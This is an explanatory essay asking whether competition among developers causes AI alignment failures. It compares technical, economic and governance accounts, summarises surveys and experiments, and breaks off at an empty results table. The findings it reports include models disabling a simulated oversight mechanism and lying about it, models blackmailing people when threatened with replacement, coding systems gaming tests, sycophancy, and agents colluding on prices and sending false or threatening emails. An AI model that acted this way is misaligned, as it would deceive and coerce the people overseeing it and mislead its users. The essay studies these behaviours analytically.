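# Competitive pressure as a claimed root cause of AI alignment failures

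## What does it mean to call competition the root of alignment failures?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what the people who build and use them intend. An alignment failure occurs when a system pursues something else. The usual explanation is that researchers lack the technical knowledge to specify the right goals, train systems to have them, and check that the training worked. Some critics, among them economists and campaigners, look instead at the conditions under which companies and governments build AI. They argue that alignment failures result from a race between developers, which rewards quick releases and strong sales over careful checking.

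The two explanations call for different remedies. If the critics are right, better training methods will achieve little until regulation, agreements between rivals or economic reform slows the race. If they are wrong, ending the race would give researchers more time but would not by itself make AI systems trustworthy.

### The failures and the rival explanation

Lists of alignment failures appear in textbooks, in reviews for governments and in essays such as the "list of lethalities" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence on four of the failures found in such lists. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing the task, as when a coding system finds a loophole that makes the tests pass while the program stays broken. Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them.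 Language models that researchers tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs. Some models have also deceived their overseers in laboratory tests. When instructed to reach a goal "at all costs", they disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Finally, goals can generalise wrongly outside training. One agent learned to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

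Bengio and colleagues trace such misbehaviour to two technical sources. Developers may train a system on an imperfect stand-in for what they want, or the system may generalise incorrectly from its training data. As they describe them, both problems can arise without competition between companies.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), who work on economics and sustainability, come closest to a scholarly statement of the opposing view in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that people must align the economic system with human values before they can align AI with them, because developers who build advanced AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would train it to pursue growth. They name competition, profit and speed as the incentives that work against safety. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the idea its popular form when he said that most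 fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism".

Some of these critics blame capitalism or the pursuit of growth, which are broader than competition. A company with no rivals could still profit from a chatbot that flatters its customers, and two governments could race to build AI without any market between them. Deciding whether competition causes alignment failures therefore will not settle whether capitalism does, or vice versa.

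### Five terms from economics

Competitive pressure is the loss of money, market share or influence that a developer faces if it moves more slowly than its rivals. A company that delays a model for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Hurry alone does not prove that this pressure exists. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, distinguishes many people building AI very fast from a situation in which going fast is the best selfish move. If developers mistakenly believe that they must hurry, correcting that belief might do more than changing the market.

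The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes these sacrifices without using the term. A developer spends money on data, testing and research, and may lose the advantage of being first because this work takes time. It may also accept worse performance, as when a maker of self-driving cars caps their speed, or forgo revenue, as when a company declines to build a facial recognition product that could erode civil liberties. These sacrifices reduce a developer's returns even without rivals, and competition adds the risk of falling behind.

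An externality is a cost that falls on people who did not decide to incur it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Brake failure could have injured pedestrians and other drivers, who had neither made nor bought the cars. A monopolist can neglect such people too, so externalities do not depend on competition. Competition makes them harder to correct, because a company that pays to protect outsiders spends money that its competitors save.

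In a collective action problem, all parties would be better off if they all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by not cooperating. Some of these problems benefit the public. Askell and colleagues point out that in a price war, the companies suffer and their customers mostly gain. Competition becomes a problem when companies compete by weakening protections for other people.

In a race to the bottom, each competitor cuts safety because the others do, until all are less safe than any of them wanted. Suppose two developers each plan six months of testing. One cuts this to three months to launch first, and the other follows. They still launch at the same time, but with half the testing. Askell and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that companies end up in much the same positions as if they had coordinated, but with riskier systems. They add that this happens only if coming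 first brings a real advantage. In some markets late entrants do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and face less uncertainty about demand and regulation. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that agreeing not to build more dangerous AI is as hard as people commonly suppose.

### Four claims that sound alike

"Competition causes alignment failures" can mean at least four things.

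The generation claim is that competitive pressure creates flaws by shaping what developers train systems to do. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) argues for a version of this claim, using experiments in which language models compete for audiences.

The release claim is that competitive pressure leads developers to run or deploy flawed systems before checking them adequately. Tristan Harris, a technology campaigner and long-standing critic of social media companies' incentives, makes a strong version of this claim in *The Narrow Path* (2025), where he describes companies under pressures that "reward taking as many shortcuts as possible".

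Calling competition the root of alignment failures means claiming that removing competitive pressure would remove most of the failures on technical lists. O'Neill and colleagues come closest to making this claim, although they criticize the growth economy as a whole.

The structural claim is that competition could cause disaster even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. The researcher Andrew Critch has defended it with stories of automated companies that compete until they no longer serve human interests.

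Nobody appears to have polled researchers on these distinctions, but the main texts on AI races support the release claim more than the root claim. Askell and colleagues argue that competition lowers investment in safety, and they list the difficulty of predicting how neural networks fail as a separate problem. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) put competitive pressure among the "risk amplifiers". They attribute misalignment itself to problems such as the difficulty of specifying objectives, and say that racing makes developers more likely to deploy systems with these flaws. Bengio and colleagues likewise discuss competition under market failures and deployment decisions, separately from the gaps in scientific understanding that stop developers from training systems reliably.

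Some writing starts with one claim and argues for another. *Why We Can't Align AI Until We Align Ourselves*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the main danger to race dynamics, externalities and incentives rather than technical failure, which sounds like the root claim. But it argues that these forces make the deployment of unsafe AI nearly certain. This is the release claim, and it assumes that unsafe AI already exists.

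Each claim has its own test.

| Claim | What would support it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Training for sales or engagement yields more deceptive or sycophantic systems than training the same model without that aim, and rivalry pushes developers to train that way | The flaws appear at the same rate whatever commercial aim guides the training |
| Release | Developers shorten their checks when a rival draws close, and flaws that longer checks would have caught reach users | Developers check just as much when rivals are far behind, or the flaws escape every test available |
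| Root | Most of the listed failures disappear where developers have no rivals | The same failures persist in unhurried work with nothing to sell |
| Structural | Systems that serve their owners faithfully still leave people much worse off as the owners compete | Law and bargaining keep competition among owners within bounds |

Evidence for the release claim does not establish the generation claim, because skipping a test does not create the flaw it would have found. Companies may also release systems prematurely for reasons other than competition. Askell and colleagues note that a company may release a harmful system because it is overconfident about the risks, and such a company could make the same mistake without competitors.

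The generation claim could be true of sycophancy, which plausibly helps to sell a product, but false of the agent that ran past the coin. Even for sycophancy, an experiment that trains a model to win customers tests the effect of a commercial aim. It doesn't test whether rivalry leads developers to adopt that aim, since a monopolist may want customers too.

Defenders of the root claim can make a better argument than citing individual rushed products: competition deprives developers of time, and with enough of it they would find methods that work. This assumes that the engineering problems can be solved with more time and that developers without rivals would spend that time on them. The second assumption is doubtful. Askell and colleagues, drawing on older economic work, think that a company with no prospect of future competitors would probably have weaker market incentives to develop its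 systems responsibly, though it would keep some. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) offers a theoretical reason to value rivals. When a market offers many models, each misaligned in a different way, strategic interaction among the providers can give a user the full benefit of one perfectly aligned model, provided that a condition called approximate market alignment holds. If so, ending competition could remove a safeguard as well as a source of pressure.

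The structural claim differs from the other three because it concerns systems that do what their owners want. Cases of reward hacking therefore neither support nor weaken it. A worry about what happens after alignment is solved can still be a form of the release claim. The essay *Alignment Is Not All You Need*, for example, warns that pressure to be first might stop developers from properly implementing an existing solution, in which case they would still release flawed systems.

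### Two comparisons

Sorting out these claims takes two comparisons. The first compares the same developer, using the same training recipe and tests, with and without a rival close behind. The second compares developers who face the same rivals but train and oversee their systems differently.

If the root claim is right, failures should drop sharply when competition eases, but only modestly when methods improve while the race continues. If the problem is mainly technical, the reverse should be true. Under the release claim, easing competition should reduce the failures that reach users but leave the number that appear in the laboratory about the same. A count of public incidents alone therefore cannot distinguish the release claim from the root claim.

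Nobody can run either comparison on the whole industry, so the evidence has to come from theoretical models, small experiments and differences between developers. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, comes close to the first comparison on paper. Firms hand computing capacity *A* to an AI agent whose flawed objective stays the same throughout. The agent diverts an amount *b* to an unauthorised task, which earns a "proxy score", for instance by passing a test without solving the problem, and leaves *A* − *b* for useful work. It chooses *b* to maximise

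*m*(*X*) · Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*),

where Π is the firm's profit and *f* is the proxy score. The term *m*(*X*) is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, given the risk of an economy-wide loss that grows with total diversion *X*.

Market forces push the agent both toward and away from diverting capacity. When agents divert more, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then earns more, which encourages the agent to divert less. But more diversion also raises the chance of the common loss, which reduces the reward for useful work without changing the proxy score, and this encourages the agent to divert more. Depending on the balance between these effects, the same agents with the same flaw can settle into an economy with little diversion or a lot. Investors do not correct for this externality because each takes the common risk as given.

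In Pinter's model, market conditions change how much damage a flaw does, but he assumes the flaw exists, so the result neither supports nor counts against the claim that competition creates such flaws. Concentrating control does not reliably reduce diversion, which can rise or fall when one AI controller directs capacity across many firms. These results are theoretical, and Pinter got the numbers he tries out by asking AI models for plausible values.

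In an extension of the model that bears on the second comparison, Pinter lets owners pay for verification that reduces their agents' incentive to divert. When every firm verifies more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, so the extra verification reduces diversion by less than a single firm would expect from its own results. If real markets behave at all like this, nobody can assign fixed shares of the blame to competition and engineering, because the effect of each depends on the other.

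## What do lists of technical failures leave out?

In Pinter's model, the harm a flawed AI agent does depends on the market around it as well as on the flaw. Most lists of alignment failures record only the flaw, such as exploiting a loophole or generalising badly. They leave out who decided to train the system that way, who approved its release, and what those people stood to lose by waiting. Several critics think this omission is harmful because it steers attention and money toward engineering fixes and away from causes that arise from how organisations interact.

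### Causes that lie between actors

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an essay for the website Lawfare, the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe wrote that people usually divided AI risks into accidents, in which a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which a person uses it for a harmful purpose. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to the engineer who could have built a better system or the user whom someone should have stopped. They added a third category, structure, for the wider conditions that make harmful decisions likely.

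Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that AI can change those conditions, for instance by helping one state find another's nuclear launchers, which weakens deterrence between them. The conditions can also change how people build AI. In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her seconds before the impact, but Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving and relied on a human operator to intervene. Zwetsloot and Dafoe attributed that choice to competition, saying engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than rivals' cars. An investigation limited to technical failures would identify the disabled brake but miss the competitive pressure behind it.

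Structure in this sense covers both the release claim and the structural claim. The Uber case illustrates the release claim, while the nuclear case is closer to the structural claim.

*TASRA* (2023), by Andrew Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, sorts society-wide AI risks by who is accountable. It first separates harm caused by one group from harm caused by many developers acting without coordination. Critch and Russell call the second kind "diffusion of responsibility", a category close to what Critch had earlier called robust agent-agnostic processes, which continue whichever particular agents take part. When one group is accountable, the category depends on what the group expected and intended. Its system may have had a bigger or worse impact than it expected, or the group may have known of the harm and allowed it for profit or influence. The remaining categories cover deliberate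 harm by criminals and by states.

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant that makes tests pass without fixing the program. On a technical list this is reward hacking, whether or not the company knew. Under Critch and Russell's scheme, it is an unexpectedly bad outcome if the company missed the flaw, and wilful indifference if the company saw the flaw and shipped anyway. A regulator or court should respond differently to these two cases, but a technical list doesn't distinguish them. However, because Critch and Russell's scheme sorts failures by accountability, it puts very different technical flaws into one category and gives an engineer little idea of how to repair any of them. It also doesn't single out competition, since a monopolist can be wilfully indifferent too.

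### Misalignment as a problem of governance

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, made a related criticism of the first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). He drew on system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt with hazards in software-controlled systems for decades. Its practitioners look for the sources of accidents in the interactions between equipment, operators, managers and regulators, as well as in broken parts. The Uber crash fits this approach well because the software left emergency braking to the operator, and Uber had not designed it to alert her.

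Dobbe acknowledged that the report identified a need for system safety methods. He objected that the dominant approach to AI safety adds organisational measures to technical ones instead of analysing the two together from the start. Competition would be one factor in such an analysis, alongside staffing, training, lines of authority and regulation. His argument therefore challenges purely technical accounts of failure but does not make competition the root cause.

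*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives the most systematic version of the sociotechnical critique. LaCroix borrows the principal-agent problem from economics. In this problem, one party (the principal), such as an employer, delegates a task to another (the agent), such as an employee, whose actions may not serve the principal's interests. In the AI version, a human is the principal and the AI system is the agent. LaCroix says an alignment problem can arise whenever the system's objective differs from the principal's true objective, or whenever one side has information the other lacks.

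LaCroix acknowledges that the analogy between AI systems and human agents is imperfect. Between two people, conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for trouble. If both have the same information, the principal can in theory write a contract that gives the agent an incentive to behave well. If their information differs, the agent may do the wrong thing even when their goals agree. In LaCroix's view, an AI system has no values apart from the objective its designers gave it, and nobody can specify that objective completely. With AI, a faulty objective can therefore cause misalignment by itself.

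From this he derives three axes along which misalignment can arise:

- **Objectives.** Designers must use a measurable stand-in for what they want. Police forces that use software to predict crime want less crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which reflect where police have patrolled. It sends more officers to heavily policed areas, they make more arrests there, and the new records appear to confirm the prediction.
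- **Information.** The people in charge may be unable to observe or verify what a system does, or to know before they deploy it what it is capable of.
- **Principals.** Developers, customers and the people affected by a system want different things, so a system may serve one group faithfully and harm another.

Progress on one axis can make progress on another harder. For example, a developer who consults more of the affected groups may find it harder to write a single objective. LaCroix also expects the difficulty to grow as systems become more general, spread into more settings and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts general-purpose models with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which has a narrow, easily formalised target and few parties with a direct stake in it. He concludes that alignment requires continuing governance, through audits, incident reporting,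 liability and public consultation, and that engineers cannot solve it by design alone.

This conclusion is strongest on the principals axis, because no training method can decide whether a company's interests should prevail over those of the people its product affects. It is weaker on the information axis. LaCroix attributes opacity largely to organisational incentives and institutional secrecy, yet he also describes neural networks with so many parameters, millions or billions, that attempts to trace how they reach an answer fail. Secrecy explains why outsiders cannot inspect a model, but the developer's own staff cannot understand it either, and a disclosure law would not solve that problem.

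Competition is not one of LaCroix's three axes. A developer with no competitors would still rely on imperfect measures, lack a full understanding of its network, and have to choose whose interests to serve. So his argument that alignment is a governance problem is not by itself a reason to believe that competitive pressure is the root cause of alignment failures. He presents his framework as a complement to technical work.

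### A different meaning of "structural"

In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026), "structural" refers to the structure of human relationships that a language model learns from text. The word can mislead readers looking for support for the economic critique. The paper builds on the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people relate in four basic ways: sharing within a group, ranking by authority, balanced exchange between equals, and pricing.

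They apply this to experiments in which models threatened with replacement resorted to blackmail. They argue that blackmail combines the coercion of authority with the logic of a trade, since the victim gets silence in return for complying. It is at the extreme end of a continuum that also includes ultimatums, debt traps and take-it-or-leave-it contracts. A model trained on treaties, lawsuits and negotiations has learned all of these. Training on human ratings makes the cooperative patterns more prominent but does not delete the others, which can reappear when the stakes are high and the model has few options.

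In this account, markets matter only as one of the things people write about. A developer with no rivals would give its model the same repertoire by training it on the same text. If Sornette and colleagues are right, their argument counts against the claim that competitive pressure is the root cause, at least for threats and coercion. It can't explain every failure on the technical lists. The agent that ran past the coin, for example, learned from playing a game and had no record of human bargaining to imitate. The account is also hard to test, because almost any bad behaviour has some precedent in human writing.

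### Where risk catalogues put competition

Some lists do include competition. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues compiled, sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains and 24 narrower categories. "Competitive dynamics" is one of six categories in the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm. Misalignment, defined to include reward hacking and wrongly generalised goals, is in a separate domain for AI system safety and limitations.

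The definition of competitive dynamics describes developers or states racing for advantage and so "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", which is nearly the release claim word for word. Competitive dynamics is a cause, whereas many neighbouring categories, such as environmental harm, are results. Slattery and colleagues assigned each risk only to the category that fitted it best, so an account in which a race leads a company to release a deceptive model can appear under the race or under the deception, but not both.

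*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate these categories. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the categories they said they knew. Sixty-eight said they knew competitive dynamics, and 125 said they knew misalignment.

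For every category, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

| Category | Chance of catastrophic harm, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
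|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Misalignment | about 17% (9% plus the reported 8-point fall) | 9% |

The ratings are almost the same and very uncertain, with a 95% interval for competitive dynamics without new safeguards of 12.0% to 21.6%. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity score. Yet when all the experts, whatever their field, chose the three risks that worried them most, neither competitive dynamics nor misalignment was among the five most common choices. Specialists may see a danger that others miss, or they may overrate the risks they study.

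The table's categories can overlap, so its figures don't show how blame divides between them. If a company rushes out a misaligned model that causes a disaster, one expert could count the disaster under competition and another under misalignment. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for the joint probability of such outcomes, which they think are probably correlated. They also warn that the figures are beliefs, not calibrated forecasts, and that people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

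The fall under pragmatic safeguards suggests that the specialists think the race can be moderated. One wrote that developers could easily do so by forming a jointly owned insurance company that would police its members, though this expert was less sure about rivalry between states. But Saeri and colleagues point out that risks with high initial ratings have more room to fall. They also left "pragmatic" vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

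The written comments address the causal question more directly. One expert called competitive dynamics "upstream" of many risks in other categories, including AI system safety. Another raised their ratings after reading colleagues' comments and concluding that severe scenarios often result from corner-cutting and pressure to deploy. A third blamed competition for chatbots that tell distressed users whatever keeps them talking, which is a form of the generation claim. The survey form had no place to record these links between categories, so an expert who thought the race caused half of all misalignment could have given the same ratings as one who thought it caused none.

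### Why keep the technical lists?

The obvious defence of sorting failures by mechanism is that it helps engineers see what to repair. The makers of the coin-seeking agent, for instance, could move the coin around during training. If they had built the agent in a hurry, knowing that would not show them what to change in it.

Grey and Segerie sort risks by cause for a similar reason, to find where someone can intervene. They ask whether the main responsibility lies with people who misuse a system, with a system that pursues the wrong goal, or with the effects of many systems on society. The last group, which they call systemic risks, includes harms that arise without any single system behaving badly, so the standard textbook scheme now covers much of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe found missing. Grey and Segerie treat race dynamics separately, as an amplifier that can worsen all three kinds of risk.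 On that view, competition doesn't belong on a list with reward hacking, just as speeding doesn't belong on a list of mechanical faults, because a mechanic can't fix it even though it makes brake failure deadlier.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reach a similar position in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* by tracing how an initial failure could spread and which barriers would have to fail. In their account, competition often does its damage by way of other causes instead of starting a disaster by itself. For example, it can influence how thoroughly developers evaluate a system, what access they give it, how much safety margin they keep, when they deploy it, and whether they are willing to coordinate an intervention. Researchers need to establish each effect in the setting they are studying. Competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and customers' preference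 for reliable products can change the outcome.

They write the general problem of control as a gap between two quantities,

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*),

where *C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences and *C*<sub>control</sub> for people's ability to understand, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever the first grows faster than the second. Competition could plausibly act on both, by hurrying capability along and drawing staff and computing power away from control. No single event need mark its influence. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that neither quantity has an agreed scale, and that a widening gap does not prove that control has become inadequate, because the safeguards may have had margin to spare.

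Supporters of the root claim can fairly reply that an underlying cause normally works through more immediate ones, so competition is no less fundamental because it acts through skipped tests and thin safety margins. A death certificate names tuberculosis and not overcrowded housing, although crowding helps the disease spread. But crowding did not create the bacterium, and supporters who call competition the root of alignment failures likewise need to show that it does more than spread them.

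### Is the dispute about facts or about sorting?

Much of the disagreement over root causes is about classification. Two investigators could agree on every detail of the Uber crash, including the engineers' motives, and still disagree about whether to classify it as a failure of the braking arrangements or a product of competition. No further evidence would settle this, because the two labels answer different questions. The choice still has practical effects, since an agency that funds research by category will pay for better sensors under one label and common safety standards under the other.

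Some of the disagreement, though, is about facts, such as whether Uber would have left emergency braking on if no rival had been testing cars, whether developers would understand their networks if they had ten more years and nothing to sell, and whether a chatbot would flatter its users less if its maker had no competitors to lose them to. Classifying technical failures doesn't settle these questions. It is therefore a mistake to infer from the lists' omission of competition either that it must be the hidden cause, as some critics do, or that it must be unimportant, as some engineers do.

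Saeri and colleagues kept the 24 categories of the MIT repository and added ratings of who is responsible for addressing each one. General-purpose AI developers were near the top for almost all of them, as were governments, regulators and standards bodies. This adds some of the accountability that Critch and Russell wanted without discarding the mechanisms that engineers need. But the ratings cover who ought to act and leave out the pressure those actors were under. A catalogue could at least collect evidence of that pressure, which any test of the release claim would need.

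## How could competition produce the failures on technical lists?

The generation claim implies that a chatbot would flatter its users less if its maker had no rivals. To support the claim for a particular failure, a critic has to show that a commercial incentive led developers to make some decision about training or testing, and that the decision produced the flaw. There is often good evidence that the decision produced the flaw, but the link from rivalry to the decision is usually a plausible guess.

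### User approval and sycophancy

Sycophancy is the failure that best supports the economic view, because developers train chatbots on people's approval. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes two answers to a question and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and uses its predictions to adjust the first model. Jessica Dai, in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023), compared the method to the focus groups that companies use to design and market products.

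If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for optimising language models for users' well-being, describes this sycophancy as a predictable result. A model that earns approval for affirming people does not learn to distinguish comforting them from endorsing their beliefs, because both score well when evaluators look only at the immediate response.

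OpenAI has documented one case of this. After users complained about a very flattering release of GPT-4o in April 2025, the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic models mislead novices, OpenAI said the clicks had weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This supports the claim that training on clicks can lead to flattery, but it doesn't show that a rival's product led OpenAI to use the clicks.

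For competition to push sycophancy upward, users would have to prefer the more flattering product. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people who made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Before deciding, they talked to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot told to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning. For the more sycophantic version, the gap was 59 points. People found that version less useful and less enjoyable, and they were slightly less willing to use it again, though that last difference was only weakly significant.

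Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time. If the market steadily rewarded flattery, newer models should flatter more. But the researchers acknowledge that current models may already flatter about as much as people like, so competition could be keeping sycophancy at that level. The study's participants also made short, separate decisions, and people who confide in a chatbot for months may want something different.

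### Test scores and reward hacking

Developers advertise their models' scores on benchmarks, standard sets of test problems, and sell coding tools partly on how many tasks they finish. When a developer trains a coding model to pass automated tests, training also reinforces the use of any loophole the model finds. Better tests would take staff time to write, and closing the loophole would lower the developer's score but not its rivals'.

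There is good evidence that poor measures lead to reward hacking, but the idea that competition makes developers accept poorer measures is conjecture. Customers who can see the problem discourage this, because a company that pays for working software will complain when it gets broken software. The economic explanation is more convincing for tasks where customers can't easily tell a real solution from a fake one.

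### Long unsupervised work and unauthorised actions

Many customers value an AI agent that can work for days without supervision more than one that keeps stopping to ask permission. A developer who wants those customers may therefore train and test its agents mainly on whether they finish the job, which could teach the agents to work around restrictions that get in the way. This is a reasonable hypothesis about how unauthorised actions arise, but nobody has traced a particular unauthorised action back through these steps.

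The nearest evidence comes from existing models running simulated businesses. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 13 leading models in a simulation built by the company Andon Labs. Typically, four agents ran rival vending-machine businesses at one location for a simulated year. They were told to run the business profitably and were told nothing about honesty or deception. The agents sent each other 2,583 emails, and an AI classifier labelled 12.6% of them misaligned because they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or price-fixing proposals. Such emails appeared in all 20 simulations.

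Much of this may have been carelessness. About 65% of the flagged emails contained false factual claims, many of which the agents could have checked. All 137 false claims about payments, for example, concerned transactions that the sender could have looked up in its bank records. Li and colleagues had reasoning to examine in 218 flagged cases, and it confirmed a misaligned intention in only 33. They suggest that training and testing may reward confident answers over checking or admitting uncertainty. If so, these false claims would come from the same kind of scoring that can produce reward hacking.

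About a fifth of the flagged emails involved collusion, such as proposals to align prices. A business with no rivals would not send such an email, although its customers might already be paying monopoly prices.

The simulation gives mixed evidence on pressure. Agents with falling revenue did not misbehave detectably more often, but only 196 emails were suitable for that test. Agents low on stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email, though the effect shrank when other AI models classified the emails. The strongest association was with other agents' conduct. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a rival had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. If this association is causal, misconduct could spread among rivals without any change in their training.

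### Speed, cost and weak oversight

A developer in a hurry can cut back on checks by having staff read fewer outputs, letting AI models grade other AI models, or putting off research into how its networks reach their answers. If these cuts only let existing flaws go unnoticed, they support the release claim. They can also support the generation claim when the developer trains on the results of its weak checks, because training then reinforces whatever looks right to a hurried grader. Dai made a similar criticism of training on human preferences, which she thought addressed how to make a chatbot that "sounds good" instead of one that is good.

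Oversight is also harder when overseers cannot read a model's reasoning. Li and colleagues saw only summaries of the models' reasoning, so they treat their count of confirmed bad intentions as a minimum. A company might withhold the full reasoning to stop competitors from copying its model, but Li and colleagues did not investigate why they received only summaries. Even full access would not solve the problem, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

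Competition can also encourage better oversight, because a model that its maker can't control is a poor product. In a 2025 essay on her newsletter, jasmi.news, Jasmine Sun says that AI companies have strong incentives to make models more controllable but much weaker incentives to limit their own market power.

### How far do the critics go?

Dai's argument mainly concerns which problems alignment researchers choose to solve. She wrote that commercial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". Companies trained chatbots to be helpful, harmless and honest, which suited a general-purpose product and made good marketing. Disagreements about values and the prevention of catastrophes were harder to turn into a product. She did not ask the companies to stop or say that their methods would never reduce harm. Her essay describes the chatbots of 2023 and explains why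 some flaws might get less attention, but it does not show that competition created them.

Sun makes a stronger claim about GPT-4o's sycophancy. She argues that it was not a problem "at the model level", because OpenAI could make the model less flattering and eventually did. In her view, the conflict was between safety and product goals, and between what users say they want and what they click on. Her argument works for the sudden increase in flattery that followed the new training signal, but less well for sycophancy in general. Conlon and Schwardmann still found ordinary models favouring users' initial leanings in 2026, and *Invisible Saboteurs* says that developers can't yet eliminate sycophancy entirely. Besides competition, Sun names governments and company leaders as sources of bad incentives.

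The blog post *Future AI Overlords vs. Present Corporate Greed* (2025) goes further and calls the misalignment of corporations with the public good the "engine" that is building misaligned AI. It draws an analogy with tobacco companies, fossil fuel companies and the banks of the 2008 financial crisis, and predicts that a listed company will build the pursuit of profit into a superhuman system. If the company wanted that, the system would be doing what its owner intended, and the danger would fall under the structural claim.

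The most extreme position comes from a contributor to an online forum, who calls alignment "structurally impossible under competitive pressure". Other writers had said that competition makes alignment harder, but this contributor argues that it will eliminate alignment by default, because developers who try to align their systems will lose to developers who don't.

This follows only if alignment always costs more than it earns and the market eliminates every developer who pays the difference. Neither is generally true. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery despite having many competitors. Dai complained that alignment research suited product development too well, which implies that some of it pays for itself. The forum author's argument is more plausible for kinds of alignment that customers won't pay extra for because they can't observe them, such as whether a model behaves the same way when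 nobody is watching. Even then, a law requiring every developer to test for them could remove much of the disadvantage.

Another forum member objected that companies would not knowingly race toward their own destruction, so the race must depend on a mistaken belief that someone can win it. The author replied that disaster could happen without anyone choosing it, because each company takes steps that benefit it in the short term. This is a fair account of how a race could continue, but it doesn't show that the companies could never agree to limits once they understood the danger.

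The author also rejected an older argument that careful, centralised development with plenty of time could probably avoid the risks. The author argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would get past any barrier people built, which would apply equally to a developer with no competitors. If that is correct, removing competitive pressure would not prevent the failure, and the claim that competition is the root cause is false.

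### The "Moloch's Bargain" experiment

The main experimental evidence for the generation claim is *Moloch's Bargain*, which Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University published in October 2025. The title refers to an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, whose name became a popular label for races to the bottom through a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. El and Zou tested whether training language models to win over an audience would also make them more deceptive.

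El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download and modify. The models had three tasks: writing sales pitches based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. The researchers instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

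The audience consisted of 20 characters, all played by a third model, GPT-4o mini. One was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The model in training wrote two messages about each item, and the characters voted for the one they preferred. El and Zou then used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce the winning message and the reasoning that led to it, by minimising

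*L*<sub>RFT</sub> = −E[log π(*m<sub>y</sub>* | *a*)],

where *a* is the source item, *m<sub>y</sub>* is the winning message with its reasoning, and π is the probability that the model assigns to writing it. Their second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the comments *t<sub>i</sub>* that the 20 characters made about the two messages:

*L*<sub>TFB</sub> = *L*<sub>RFT</sub> − λE[Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log π(*t<sub>i</sub>* | *a*, *m*<sub>1</sub>, *m*<sub>2</sub>)],

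with λ set to 1, so that both aims count equally.

The trained models won about 53% to 55% of the votes on average against their untrained versions, depending on the task and method. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for problems, and the table gives the percentage it flagged.

| Problem (task) | Qwen: untrained | Qwen: rejection fine-tuning | Qwen: text feedback | Llama: untrained | Llama: rejection fine-tuning | Llama: text feedback |
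|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
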